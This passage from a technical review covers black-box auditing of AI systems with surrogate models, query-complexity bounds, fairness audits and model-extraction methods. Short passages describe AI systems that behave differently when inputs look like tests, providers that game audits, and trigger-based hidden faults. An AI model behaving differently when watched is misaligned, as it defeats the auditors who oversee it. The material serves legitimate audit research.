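Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. The network's design may pull the positions inwards, or the twin may be closer to the truth, because the classical method assumes that a neuron simply adds up the light in its field. When they showed the twin the same dots and analysed its simulated responses in the classical way, the resulting centres closely matched those from the animals. So the twin responded to dots much as the neurons did, even though one of its internal numbers did not represent quite what it was labelled as.

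An auditor who reads a weight for "postcode" out of a surrogate could make the same mistake. It is safer to change the postcode in both systems' inputs and compare how their outputs change.

The same study also gives a good reason for using a surrogate as evidence. Ding and colleagues estimated how similarly pairs of neurons respond to natural videos. In three test mice, they obtained a benchmark from 30 clips shown ten times each. The twin's estimates, based on 250 simulated clips, were closer to this benchmark than estimates from direct recordings with six clips. A well-fitted surrogate can therefore be more accurate than direct measurements when those are scarce, but the team needed a much larger set of recordings to show this.

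Some researchers say that each new kind of stimulus needs its own validation. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that in V4, the network layers that best match a neuron often differ between natural and synthetic images. An experimenter who picks a layer using photographs may therefore rely on the wrong features when searching with synthetic images.

### Model metamers

A model can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On similar photographs, the network would agree with people almost every time. To find out whether it relies on the animal or the camera, an investigator needs inputs for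 which the two explanations predict different answers.

*Model metamers* are one source of such inputs. They are different inputs that produce nearly the same activity inside a model. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made them from networks that recognise objects or spoken words, using the networks as stand-in models of human perception.

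The team recorded the activity that a photograph x produced at one stage of a network. They then started from an image of random noise, z, and adjusted it by gradient descent to shrink the distance between the two patterns of activity:

‖f(z) − f(x)‖

Here f is the network up to the chosen stage. Later stages depend only on the output of f, so when both images produce the same activity at that stage, the network gives them the same label.

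People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, they recognised metamers from the last stages at close to the chance rate of one in 16, and many of these metamers looked like noise. The speech networks gave similar results. Three of these vision networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a standard benchmark for predicting brain recordings. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's brain-prediction score and how recognisable its metamers were.

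The procedure needs gradients from the surrogate but only answers from the target, so it works with black-box access. The auditor starts from an application whose outcome is already on record and searches for a very different one that produces the same activity, or just the same score, in the surrogate. The auditor then sends the new application to the bank. If the decision changes, the bank's model uses some difference between the two applications that the surrogate has not learned. Each test takes one query. An unchanged decision is weak evidence if the bank returns only "yes" or "no", because many unrelated applications would get the same answer. Log-odds would make the comparison much more precise.

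Feather and colleagues point out that a model that returned its input unchanged would pass the test, because its only metamer is the original input. Metamers reveal differences that should affect the surrogate but don't. They cannot reveal differences that affect the surrogate but not the target. To find those, the auditor would need inputs that the target itself treats alike. *MAME*, a method for exploring metamers with feedback from people, starts from the idea that when different inputs produce the same output in an unknown system, whatever they have in common is a clue to what the system is sensitive to. Finding such inputs requires querying the target throughout the search.

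Feather and colleagues deliberately did not require their metamers to look natural, because that requirement would have hidden some of the differences they were looking for. An auditor of a loan model would probably have to require valid applications, which makes the test less demanding but limits it to inputs that could affect somebody.

### Controversial stimuli

A *controversial stimulus* is an input to which two models give clearly different answers. Golan and colleagues used such inputs to compare nine networks that read handwritten digits. All nine did well on ordinary digits, so those could hardly show which network was most like a person.

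For two networks A and B, they searched for an image that A would read as one digit and B as another. If the digits are 7 and 3, the score of an image is

c = min{ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

where P_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. Because the score is the smallest of the four numbers, it is high only when A is confident of a 7 and no 3 while B is confident of the reverse. If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.85 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the score is 0.85. The team started from noise, raised the score by gradient ascent and accepted images that reached 0.75.

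Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Nobody can agree with both networks about such an image, so each person's ratings count against at least one of them. Often they counted against both, because images made from two networks that had learned only to assign labels were usually unrecognizable. A network that had learned what each digit looks like predicted people's ratings best, though no network fully explained them.

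Text is harder to search than images because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues addressed this in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022). They looked for pairs of sentences that two language models rank in opposite order of probability. They either picked the sentences from a large collection or altered natural sentences repeatedly until the models' rankings differed. They produced hundreds of pairs using nine models.

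An auditor could apply the method by fitting two surrogates of different designs to the same record of loan decisions, then searching for applications that one would accept and the other would reject. The bank's decision on such an application would show which surrogate is wrong about it. If the surrogates agree on 95% of ordinary applications, the auditor would need 20 random queries on average to find one disagreement.

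Such probes improve the surrogates, but they don't necessarily find faults. The auditor can aim for both by searching for an application where one surrogate predicts that a change of postcode will flip the decision and the other predicts that it won't. The auditor can then query the bank twice, once with each postcode, to learn whether the fault is real and which surrogate predicted correctly.

### Checking a stimulus on several fitted models

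If a search exploits an error in one surrogate, a second surrogate with different errors may expose it. The dual-feature team used a second model to check its extreme images. This model had the same design as the first but different starting weights for V1, and a completely different design for V4. In both areas, the second model's predictions for the extreme images were also near the top or bottom of its predictions for 200,000 natural images.

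The metamer experiments support this kind of check. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on other networks and found that, across 219 stages of vision models, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks recognised. Many of the failures were specific to one network, so a second network could have detected them before people saw the images.

What the check misses is easiest to see by splitting the error in two. Let T(x) be the target's true response to input x, s(x) the error that all the surrogates share, and e_k(x) the error peculiar to surrogate k. The predictions of two surrogates are then

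S_1(x) = T(x) + s(x) + e_1(x)

S_2(x) = T(x) + s(x) + e_2(x)

and the difference between them is e_1(x) − e_2(x). The shared error has cancelled, so the surrogates can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Averaging a hundred of them would reduce the individual errors and leave s(x) untouched. Golan and colleagues note a similar limit on their method: an image that misleads both networks in the same way is not controversial.

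Shared errors are likely when the models learn from the same data. In the dual-feature study, the team trained both V1 models on the same recordings, and the V4 models also shared the same recorded neurons. Any mistake in the recordings, or any kind of image missing from them, would affect both models. The study concludes that the check confirms genuine tuning rather than model artefacts, but the check can rule out only artefacts that the two models do not share.

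In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a single twin for each visual area. For each neuron, they had a language model describe the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses, generated new images from the descriptions, and scored those images on the same twin. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new image scored above the 95th percentile of natural images. Random images that were shifted, resized and rotated in the same way did so for only 8.8%. Images generated from descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons did less well, reaching the equivalent low threshold for 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random images.

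These figures show that words can capture much of what the twin responds to. They do not measure success on real neurons, because no monkey saw the new images. If the twin wrongly ranked some images at the top, the same error would raise the scores of new images like them. The paragraphs that failed in Antonello and colleagues' scanner tests had also generally scored well on the fitted models.

### How an AI target differs from a neuron

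An AI system is easier to study than a neuron in several ways. The monkeys in the dual-feature study completed at most 1,400 trials a day, of 15 images each, which gave up to 20,000 responses per neuron. In one of the recordings Ding and colleagues used, 38% of the trials were unusable because the camera lost track of the pupil, most often when the mouse closed its eye. An AI service can answer many queries in parallel and does not get tired, so the auditor's budget or the provider's rules usually limit the number of queries. The auditor also knows exactly what text went in, whereas a neuron's response depends on where the animal is looking and how alert it is.

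Animal experiments are more efficient in one way, because each picture tests every recorded neuron at once. An auditor can recover some of this efficiency by scoring each reply for several properties, such as accuracy, tone and refusal.

The auditor can also choose a surrogate with the same general design as the target, whereas no existing network is built like a visual cortex. But a language model does far more than a single neuron. If sessions with 7,500 to 15,000 different images left almost half of the V4 neurons poorly modelled, a similar number of replies is unlikely to produce a faithful copy of a whole language model. Copying a narrow behaviour, such as decisions on a standard loan form, is more realistic.

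A neuron's output is one noisy number, which an experimenter can average over repeats and use directly in a search, whereas a language model produces open-ended text. The text contains much more information but has no obvious maximum, so the auditor first has to turn it into a number. Where log-odds are not available, a person or another model has to grade the replies, and the surrogate learns any grading errors. The choice of grade also limits what a search can find. For example, a surrogate fitted to whether the target refuses a request will not reveal that some of the target's answers are false.

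A more serious difficulty is that neuroscientists usually look for the peak of a common response, while auditors often look for rare faults. In the dual-feature study, the twins' predictions for non-sparse V4 neurons rose gradually as images became more similar to the neuron's best image and less similar to its worst. These two similarities explained 23% of the variation on average. Responses to ordinary images therefore contain some information about which direction leads to the peak, but ordinary data may contain none about a fault. For example, if a loan model approves every application containing a particular phrase, thousands of applications without the phrase show no trace of the fault, and a surrogate fitted to them has no basis for ranking the phrase highly.

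The twins identified strong stimuli for sparse neurons, but this offers auditors only limited encouragement, because the twins had learned from thousands of images, which probably included some that excited each neuron. For an auditor, the equivalent would be a record that already contains a few examples of the fault, or of something milder that leads up to it, like the falls of the half-trained humanoids that Uesato and colleagues used. Without such examples, finding the fault can take a very large number of queries, a number that proofs about rare faults make precise.

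A surrogate can also become outdated. A neuron's responses drift, but a provider can replace an entire AI system overnight. An auditor can check for changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts among the probes, as Ponce and colleagues did with reference images. This would reveal a new model or a broad change in behaviour, but it could miss a change that affects only a few inputs. A provider who wants to defeat the audit could also keep the answers to the fixed prompts unchanged.

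Finally, an AI system may behave differently when the input looks like a test, whereas a neuron does not try to mislead the experimenter. Checking every probe on the target protects the auditor from a bad surrogate only if the target's answers during the audit match those it would give in ordinary use. If they don't, the surrogate learns the test behaviour, and checking its probes on the target won't reveal the error. Probes from an unrestricted search are especially prone to this problem because they tend to look strange. Probes picked from real users' requests are harder to recognise as tests, so an auditor who suspects this behaviour has a reason to use the surrogate to screen existing text, even where gradient search would find probes with higher scores.

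## Theory of how many queries it takes to copy a model or to audit one

An auditor who fits a surrogate to a target's answers is making a partial copy of the target. Computer scientists have proved limits on how many queries copying takes, and for some models the number is far more than any auditor could make. But many audits need much less than a copy, because the auditor only has to estimate a single number, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. The number of queries needed then depends mainly on what the auditor knows about the target in advance and on whether the provider may change the model after the audit.

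### A nine-neuron network that takes millions of queries to copy

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some very small networks take an extremely large number of queries to copy exactly. These networks return zero everywhere except inside one small box of inputs. If each input feature can take p values and the box fixes k of the features, only one input in p^k produces a nonzero output.

Such a network needs just 3k neurons in its hidden layer. For each of the k features, three neurons together produce a bump, which is zero unless the feature x lies between two values a and b, and which rises to 1 at the midpoint m:

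bump(x) = 2/(b − a) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b)]

Here ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The output neuron adds the k bumps, subtracts k − 1, and returns zero if the result is negative. Each bump is at most 1, so the sum can exceed k − 1 only if all k features are inside their intervals.

There are p^k networks of this kind, one for each box, and the boxes do not overlap. Suppose the auditor knows that the target is one of these networks but not which one. A query inside the target's box identifies the target. Any other query returns zero and eliminates only the network whose box it hit. In the worst case, the auditor has to try practically every box. Access to raw scores does not help, because a query outside the target's box returns a score of zero whichever of the remaining networks is the target.

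A pixel in an ordinary 8-bit image can take 256 values. With p = 256 and k = 3, the hidden layer has nine neurons and the number of boxes is 256³, or 16,777,216. The auditor may need 16.8 million queries, and would need about 8.4 million on average if every box were equally likely. With 1,000 queries, the auditor has a 0.006% chance of finding the right box.

Suppose an image classifier works normally except when three particular pixels have three particular values. A surrogate without the fault matches it on 99.999994% of random inputs. If the fault depended on four pixels, there would be 4.3 billion possible combinations of values. The number is even larger for text. If a language model misbehaves only after one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences.

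The search takes so many queries because the network doesn't respond to a partly correct trigger. If getting one pixel right shifted the score a little, an auditor who knew which pixels mattered could vary them one at a time and find all three values in at most 3 × 256 = 768 queries. A surrogate can learn from small shifts like these. Without them, the auditor's best hope is a good guess about the trigger. Testing a list of 1,000 suspicious phrases takes only 1,000 queries and doesn't require a surrogate.

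### Checking a copy, and copying deep networks

Suppose an auditor has a surrogate that has matched the target on every query so far. Jagielski and colleagues show that confirming that the two networks match exactly on all inputs is NP-hard, even for someone who has the weights of both, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every pair of networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

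The proof builds a puzzle called subset sum into a network. The puzzle is to determine whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total. Each input to the network switches one number on or off, and three neurons form a bump around the total, so the output is nonzero only when the selected numbers add up to it. With the numbers 14, 23, 31 and 47 and a total of 70, the network returns zero for every input except the one that selects 23 and 47. Checking whether such a network is equivalent to one that always returns zero therefore means determining whether the puzzle has a solution. Four numbers allow only 16 selections, which are easy to check, but 100 numbers allow about 10^30. Many pairs of networks will be easier to compare, but an auditor can't assume that a given pair will be.

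Jagielski and colleagues also restate a result by Das and others about learning deep networks with random weights using *statistical query* methods, which use data only through noisy averages. These methods include gradient descent, the usual way to fit a neural surrogate. The number of samples they need for a faithful copy grows exponentially with the network's depth.

This result is less worrying than the one for box networks, because nobody deploys a network with random weights, and training may leave a structure that is easier to learn. Assumptions about structure can also greatly change how many queries are needed. In experiments, Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly, with a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of inputs times the number of hidden neurons, but their method assumes that awkward cases like the box do not occur.

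### Language models of low rank

*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) also gives a positive result for low-rank language models. In its setting, a copier can choose any opening of a text, including the first words of the model's own reply, and receives a random continuation from the model without any probabilities.

For each length of opening, a table can describe a language model, with a row for every possible opening and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that opening. The model has rank S if every row in each table is a weighted sum of the same S rows from that table. The copier then needs to learn only those S rows and how to combine them. A hidden Markov model with S hidden states, an early kind of language model that moves between the states and produces a word at each step, has rank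 S or less.

Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds a small set of openings for each length whose rows can represent those of all the others. It then learns to express each of those openings, extended by one token, in terms of the set for the next length. To write a text, the copy updates its S weights after every token. Small errors in these updates would normally multiply over a long text, so the algorithm corrects the weights at every step by solving an optimisation problem. The number of queries is polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, where O is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, T is the length of the texts and η is the permitted error.

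This result is compatible with the box networks because it measures error by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the copy give to any set of texts. How much a text counts depends on how often the model writes it. If the model would write a certain trigger phrase in only one text in a billion, a copy that gets everything after the phrase wrong is still within one billionth of the original. But a user can type the phrase. To be sure of copying a fault that the phrase triggers, the auditor would have to set η below one in a billion, and the number of queries grows with 1/η.

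A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. If the number were only S × O × T, a model of rank 1,000 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 1,000 tokens would take 50 billion queries.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) tests whether real language models have low rank. It builds similar tables from the models' raw scores instead of probabilities, and finds that tables from a wide range of modern models are close to low rank. It also shows that a response to one prompt can be generated by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

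A second paper by the same researchers, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), gives a polynomial-time algorithm for copying models that are approximately low rank in this sense. The algorithm needs access to the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary after any text, not just the few most likely tokens.

The theorem requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to shrink as fast as 1/d^C, for some large constant C. On OLMo2-1b, an open language model, the measured error shrank as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, raising the rank from 5 to 500 removes only 37% of the error, and halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. The guarantee therefore does not yet cover OLMo2-1b, the only model on which the researchers tested the condition. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that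 writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and wrote readable but odd sentences, such as "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

### Measuring one number

An auditor who wants to know only how a bank's approval rates differ between two groups can leave most of the bank's model unlearned. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study audits of this gap, which statisticians call *demographic parity*:

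μ = Pr(approved | group 1) − Pr(approved | group 0)

The simplest method is to query random applicants from each group and compare the approval rates. With about 770 applicants per group, or 1,540 in total, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many queries. The number of queries does not depend on the model's size or design. A fault that affects one applicant in 16.8 million hardly changes either approval rate, so it does not matter for this estimate. Random sampling is therefore a strong competitor to any method that uses a surrogate.

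An auditor can do much better with some knowledge of how the target works. Suppose the bank has disclosed that it approves everyone whose income is above a cut-off, and that the cut-off is one of 1,024 possible values. If the auditor always queries an applicant whose income is in the middle of the remaining range, each answer eliminates half the remaining values, so ten queries identify the cut-off. The auditor can then calculate the gap from the incomes in each group.

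The *version space* is the set of surrogates in a given model family that agree with every answer the target has given so far. A query is useful when these surrogates disagree on it, as with the controversial stimuli that Golan and colleagues used to compare digit-reading networks. The auditor can stop once all the remaining surrogates have nearly the same gap, even if more than one remains.

### A provider that changes the model after the audit

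Yan and Zhang worry that companies will try to game audits, and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent. In their scenario, the provider answers honestly during the audit and replaces the model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audited queries, because the auditor could repeat them, but it can answer any other query differently.

Random sampling offers little protection against this. Suppose one group has 800 members and the auditor queries 400 of them at random. This gives a good estimate of the group's approval rate, but if the provider's model family is flexible enough, the provider can then change its decisions on the other 400 and move the gap by up to 50 percentage points.

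Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate is within ε of the gap for every model left in the version space. The estimate then remains valid if the provider switches to any of those models. The auditor can stop and report the midpoint once the highest and lowest gaps in the version space differ by at most 2ε.

The smallest number of queries that guarantees this follows from treating the audit as a game. The auditor picks an input x, and an opponent picks whichever answer y will prolong the audit, as long as some model in the family agrees with all the answers given. For a version space V, the cost is

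Cost(V) = 0, if the gaps in V differ by at most 2ε

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V after answer y to x), otherwise

No auditor that picks its queries by a fixed rule can guarantee a lower number. Unfortunately, calculating the number is impractical. Yan and Zhang prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate it well, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that runs in n^O(log log n) time, only slightly slower than polynomial. They therefore offer a practical method, which uses a surrogate to plan the queries:

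1. Fit a surrogate from the known family to all the answers so far.
2. Start a list of test inputs. Search the family for the models with the highest and lowest gaps among those that agree with the surrogate on the whole list. If the two gaps differ by more than 2ε, add inputs on which either model disagrees with the surrogate, and search again.
3. When the two gaps are close enough, send the list to the target.
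4. If the target agrees with the surrogate on the whole list, stop and report the midpoint of the two gaps. If not, go back to step 1 with the new answers.

With a suitable fitting rule, the method produces at most about 20 wrong surrogates before it succeeds when the family contains a million models. The total number of queries is at most about 20 times the optimum, multiplied by some logarithmic factors.

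Yan and Zhang tested the method on logistic regression models, using data on criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and on school students. With budgets of 20 to 120 queries, it always left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or a standard active-learning method. Either their method or the active-learning one usually estimated the gap more accurately than random sampling, but neither was consistently better than the other. BAFA, a more recent method for audits with few queries, builds on this approach.

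The guarantee holds only if the bank's model belongs to the family that the auditor searched. Otherwise, the true gap may lie outside the reported range, even though every answer on the final list matches the target's.

### When no strategy beats random sampling

A cut-off rule is easy to audit because each answer reveals many others. If the bank approves an applicant who earns £30,000, it must also approve everyone who earns more. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examine the opposite extreme, where the provider's model family can fit any labelling of the inputs. For every model in such a family and every possible set of queries, the gaps in the version space cover a range of

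2 − (q₁ + q₀)

where q₁ is the share of group 1 that the auditor has queried and q₀ is the share of group 0. The full range, before any queries, is 2, because the gap can lie anywhere from −1 to +1.

The proof compares the two most extreme models left in the version space. Both give the recorded answers on the queried applicants. On all the others, one model approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, and the other does the reverse. Both models exist because the family can fit any labelling, and the difference between their gaps equals the formula. The formula depends on the queries only through the number made in each group. Because one applicant's answer gives no information about another's, a carefully chosen set of queries gives no more protection than a random set with the same number from each group.

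For example, an auditor who queries 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8 out of 2 for the gap. Guaranteeing the gap to within 5 percentage points requires a range of 0.1, so the auditor has to query 95% of each group. With 10,000 applicants, that is 9,500 queries, compared with about 1,540 to estimate the gap of a model that stays the same.

An auditor who knows nothing about the provider's model family is in the same position, because every labelling is then possible. Saving any queries therefore requires some knowledge of the family, but that knowledge may not be enough. Godinot and colleagues give the example of a model that memorises decisions for a limited number of inputs and rejects the rest. With 1,000 possible inputs and room to memorise 500, even the best choice of 300 queries leaves a range of about 1. With 100 queries and room for more than 700, the best choice does no better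 than a random one. They also extend the theorem, with a slightly weaker bound, to models that can fit any answers on the audited inputs and still generalise well elsewhere, as many large networks can.

Godinot and colleagues tested 500 configurations of linear models, small neural networks and tree-based models on three datasets, querying 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that generalised best left almost no room for manipulation, so a provider that only wants an accurate model will often have one that is easy to audit. But a provider that wanted to evade the audit could usually choose a configuration that was hard to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. They conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access.

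### Where choosing queries still pays

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the provider can change every answer that the auditor has not recorded. The two extreme models in the proof would make no commercial sense, since each would approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other outside the audited cases. A real bank has to make money from its loans, which limits how much it can change its model. A rule requiring providers to keep using the audited model would remove the threat if it could be enforced.

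Even with an honest provider, choosing queries carefully hardly helps for some model families. Yan and Zhang measure a family's flexibility by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If this number is larger than 1/ε², random sampling is close to optimal for at least some populations and models. For a margin ε of 2.5 percentage points, 1/ε² is 1,600, and large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension.

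These limits don't rule out success in ordinary cases, because a real model usually treats similar applicants alike. A surrogate can exploit this regularity even if the auditor doesn't treat its predictions as evidence. The auditor first calculates the gap on the surrogate for every applicant on file, which takes no queries, then sends the target a fresh random sample and uses the answers to estimate the surrogate's average error in each group. Subtracting these errors gives an estimate that is right on average, however bad the surrogate is. If approval rates are near 50% and the surrogate has a fidelity of 95% in both groups, the variance of each correction is at most 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the approvals. The auditor then needs about 310 queries instead of 1,540 for the same precision. Fitting the surrogate also takes queries, so the auditor gains nothing if fitting takes more than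 about 1,200.

Searching for faults also differs from bounding a gap. Once two queries have confirmed that changing the postcode flips a decision, the provider can repair the model but can't undo the recorded answers. The theorem by Godinot and colleagues does not limit how quickly an auditor can find such a case, whereas the box networks do, but only for faults that give no partial response.

### More than two groups

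Audits often compare several groups, usually by measuring the largest gap between any two of them. The number of pairs rises quickly, from six with four groups to 45 with ten, but an auditor using random sampling needs only one estimate per group, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, prove bounds for a different kind of query. The auditor submits one applicant from each group, and the provider returns only the differences between the decisions. If two applicants get the same decision, the auditor does not learn whether it was an approval or a rejection. The auditor's surrogate (the "bias probe" of the title) predicts these differences instead of the decisions. If the surrogate is wrong on a share ε of the queries, its estimate of any gap between groups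 is off by at most 2ε.

The bounds depend on two properties of the family of possible surrogates. The *Daniely–Shwartz dimension*, D, is the largest number of queries for which the family contains a set of answer patterns where any single answer can change while the others stay the same. The *multi-star number*, s, is the largest number of queries for which one model has, for each query, a rival that differs from it on that query alone. An auditor can rule out such a rival only by sending that query. The box networks have the same structure for ordinary queries, since those with exactly k features are p^k rivals to a model that always returns zero.

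Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and for a fixed small chance of failure, the number of queries required lies between these limits:

lower limit: max{D, min(s, 1/ε)}

upper limit: min{s, D/ε}

With D = 10, ε = 0.01 and a multi-star number of 16.8 million, the lower limit is 100 queries and the upper limit is 1,000. The multi-star number doesn't affect either limit because the auditor accepts being wrong on 1% of queries, and a rival model that differs on a single query is well within that allowance. The auditor therefore saves queries by giving up on rare faults. This saving also requires a model family with a small D, so it isn't available to an auditor who has to allow for every possible labelling.

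In tests with two groups and linear models, Ajarra and Basu's method had an average error of 0.00002 on the COMPAS data, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's. Both errors are too small to matter in practice. A more important difference may be that the answers to Ajarra and Basu's queries reveal less about the model, which could make a provider more willing to accept the audit. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding a small set of these queries that would identify the model is NP-complete. But because the answers reveal less, they are also less useful for fitting a surrogate of the model's decisions, and so for finding faults other than the gap.

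Ajarra and Basu also consider a provider that falsifies some of its answers during the audit. Their method replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common answer. Suppose the provider falsifies each answer with a probability of at most p, and a similar query has a different honest answer with a probability of at most r. An audit that would otherwise need N queries, with a permitted failure probability of δ, then has to repeat each one about

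2/(1 − 2β)² · ln(2N/δ) times, where β = p + r − pr

With p = 0.2, r = 0.1, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 110 repeats, or 110,000 queries in all. The method works only if β is below one half, so it fails if the provider recognises the auditor and answers every query from a substitute model.

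## Extraction experiments and how closely a copy matches its source

The theorems on query counts concern the hardest possible networks, but researchers have also tried *model extraction*, which means building a copy of a model from its outputs on chosen queries, on ordinary trained networks. They either train a surrogate on the target's outputs, as in step 2 of the auditor's loop, or treat the outputs as equations and solve for the target's weights. Only the second method has produced copies that match the target on every test input, and so far only for small networks.

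### Solving for the weights

The two-layer networks whose weights Jagielski and colleagues recovered have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Let w_i be the weights into neuron i, b_i its bias (a constant added to its input) and a_i the weight out of it. The network's raw score for an input x is then

f(x) = Σ_i a_i · ReLU(w_i · x + b_i) + c

As the input moves along a straight line, the score changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off. At that point the graph of the score bends, and the method uses these bends.

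1. Move the input along a random line and find the bends. Each one shows where a single neuron switches.
2. At each bend, nudge one input feature up and then down, and compare the slope of the score on the two sides. Every other neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so the difference for feature j is ± a_i · w_ij.
3. Divide the difference for one feature by the difference for another. The unknown a_i cancels and leaves the ratio of the two weights. If the differences are 6 for income and 2 for age, the neuron's weight on income is three times as large as its weight on age. Nudging both features together shows whether the two weights have the same sign.
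4. Find out which side of the bend switches the neuron on, then solve for the remaining weights with ordinary linear algebra.

For networks of 12,500 to 50,000 parameters (weights and biases) that classify handwritten digits, the copies gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, they differed on two images. The method used about 12 queries per parameter, or 1.2 million for the largest of these networks.

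The method also needs a target that returns raw scores with 64-bit precision and accepts any input, including ones that don't resemble real images. It would fail on a bank's model that returns only "approved" or "rejected", because those outputs have no slope to measure.

Depth also makes extraction harder. In a deeper network, bends from different layers appear together, and the auditor can set a later neuron's inputs only indirectly, through the layers before it. Small numerical errors in the first layer also grow in later layers. In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) recovered a digit-reading network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, a clear improvement on earlier work.

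Recent papers relax some of the conditions but not all. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the network's layout, but still assumes complete outputs and a free choice of inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) deals with targets that return only labels. It reports that an existing method for recovering the signs of the weights made errors in the deeper layers of a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, so its attack on a layer of such a network used the true parameters of all the layers before it. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines weight recovery with training on labels, but its experiments use the target's gradients, internal activations and parameters, which an outside auditor does not have.

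Even at 12 queries per parameter, extracting a language model with 70 billion parameters would take 840 billion queries, and these extraction methods are for much simpler networks. An auditor has to train a surrogate instead.

### Training on the target's answers

Training a surrogate takes far fewer queries and works with whatever output the target returns. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories. The surrogate's fidelity on new photographs was 54% with 250 queries, 74% with 1,000 and 87% with 4,000. When the surrogate also learned from photographs that the target had not labelled, its fidelity was 89%, 91% and 94% for the same numbers of queries.

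A fidelity of 94% sounds high, but it is possible to work out how many of the target's mistakes such a surrogate can have copied. Where the target is right, matching it and being right are the same thing. Fidelity and task accuracy can therefore differ only where the target is wrong:

fidelity − task accuracy = share of mistakes copied − share of mistakes corrected

The surrogate gave the same answer as the target on 93.99% of the 10,000 test photographs (its fidelity) and the correct answer on 93.29% (its task accuracy), so it copied about 70 more of the target's mistakes than it corrected. The target made about 425 mistakes, so the surrogate can have copied at most about 247 of them, or 58%. An auditor relying on this surrogate to find the target's mistakes would miss at least two in five of them.

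Some of the agreement would also occur without copying, because two good classifiers are both usually right. In a larger experiment, Jagielski and colleagues had the target, an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, label 1.3 million other photographs, and trained a surrogate on the results. Fidelity was 96.2% on a lenient measure that allows the surrogate five guesses. The same network reached 95.1% when trained on the photographs' published labels, without any queries to the target, so the 1.3 million queries added about one percentage point.

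### Why copies of the same model differ

Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues trained sets of ten surrogates on one target's labels for pictures of clothing, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The surrogates in each set agreed with each other on about 93.4% of ordinary test images. When the researchers fixed both sources of randomness, leaving only small variations in the processor's arithmetic, agreement rose only to 93.7%.

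The surrogates agreed much less on unusual inputs. With nothing fixed, agreement was 67% for images altered to mislead the target and 60% for random noise. Among ordinary images, they agreed most on typical examples of each category. On the unusual inputs that a search tends to reach, a surrogate's answer may therefore depend more on chance in its training than on the target's behavior. Comparing several surrogates would reveal this.

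In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of low fidelity. *Knowledge distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller or better model. Their teacher and student had the same design, so the student had the capacity to match the teacher. The student was also trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which many auditors don't get.

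Agreement between the copy and its source passed 99% for a very small digit-reading network when the team added hundreds of thousands of extra images. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 categories, agreement on new photographs stayed below 80%, however many synthetic images the team added. Agreement was also low with other network designs and datasets, and with a text classifier.

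Stanton and colleagues then checked whether the student matched the teacher on its own training data. A smaller version of the network agreed with its teacher on 79% of that data after the usual 300 passes, and on 83% after 5,000. Gradient descent was settling on a different solution from the teacher's. To test this explanation, they started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights θ_t and random weights θ_r:

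θ_s = λ · θ_t + (1 − λ) · θ_r

The student still matched the teacher poorly when λ was 0.25 or below, but agreed with it almost completely at 0.375. A student that starts close enough to the teacher's trained weights can find the teacher's solution, but an outside auditor does not have those weights. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference to agreement.

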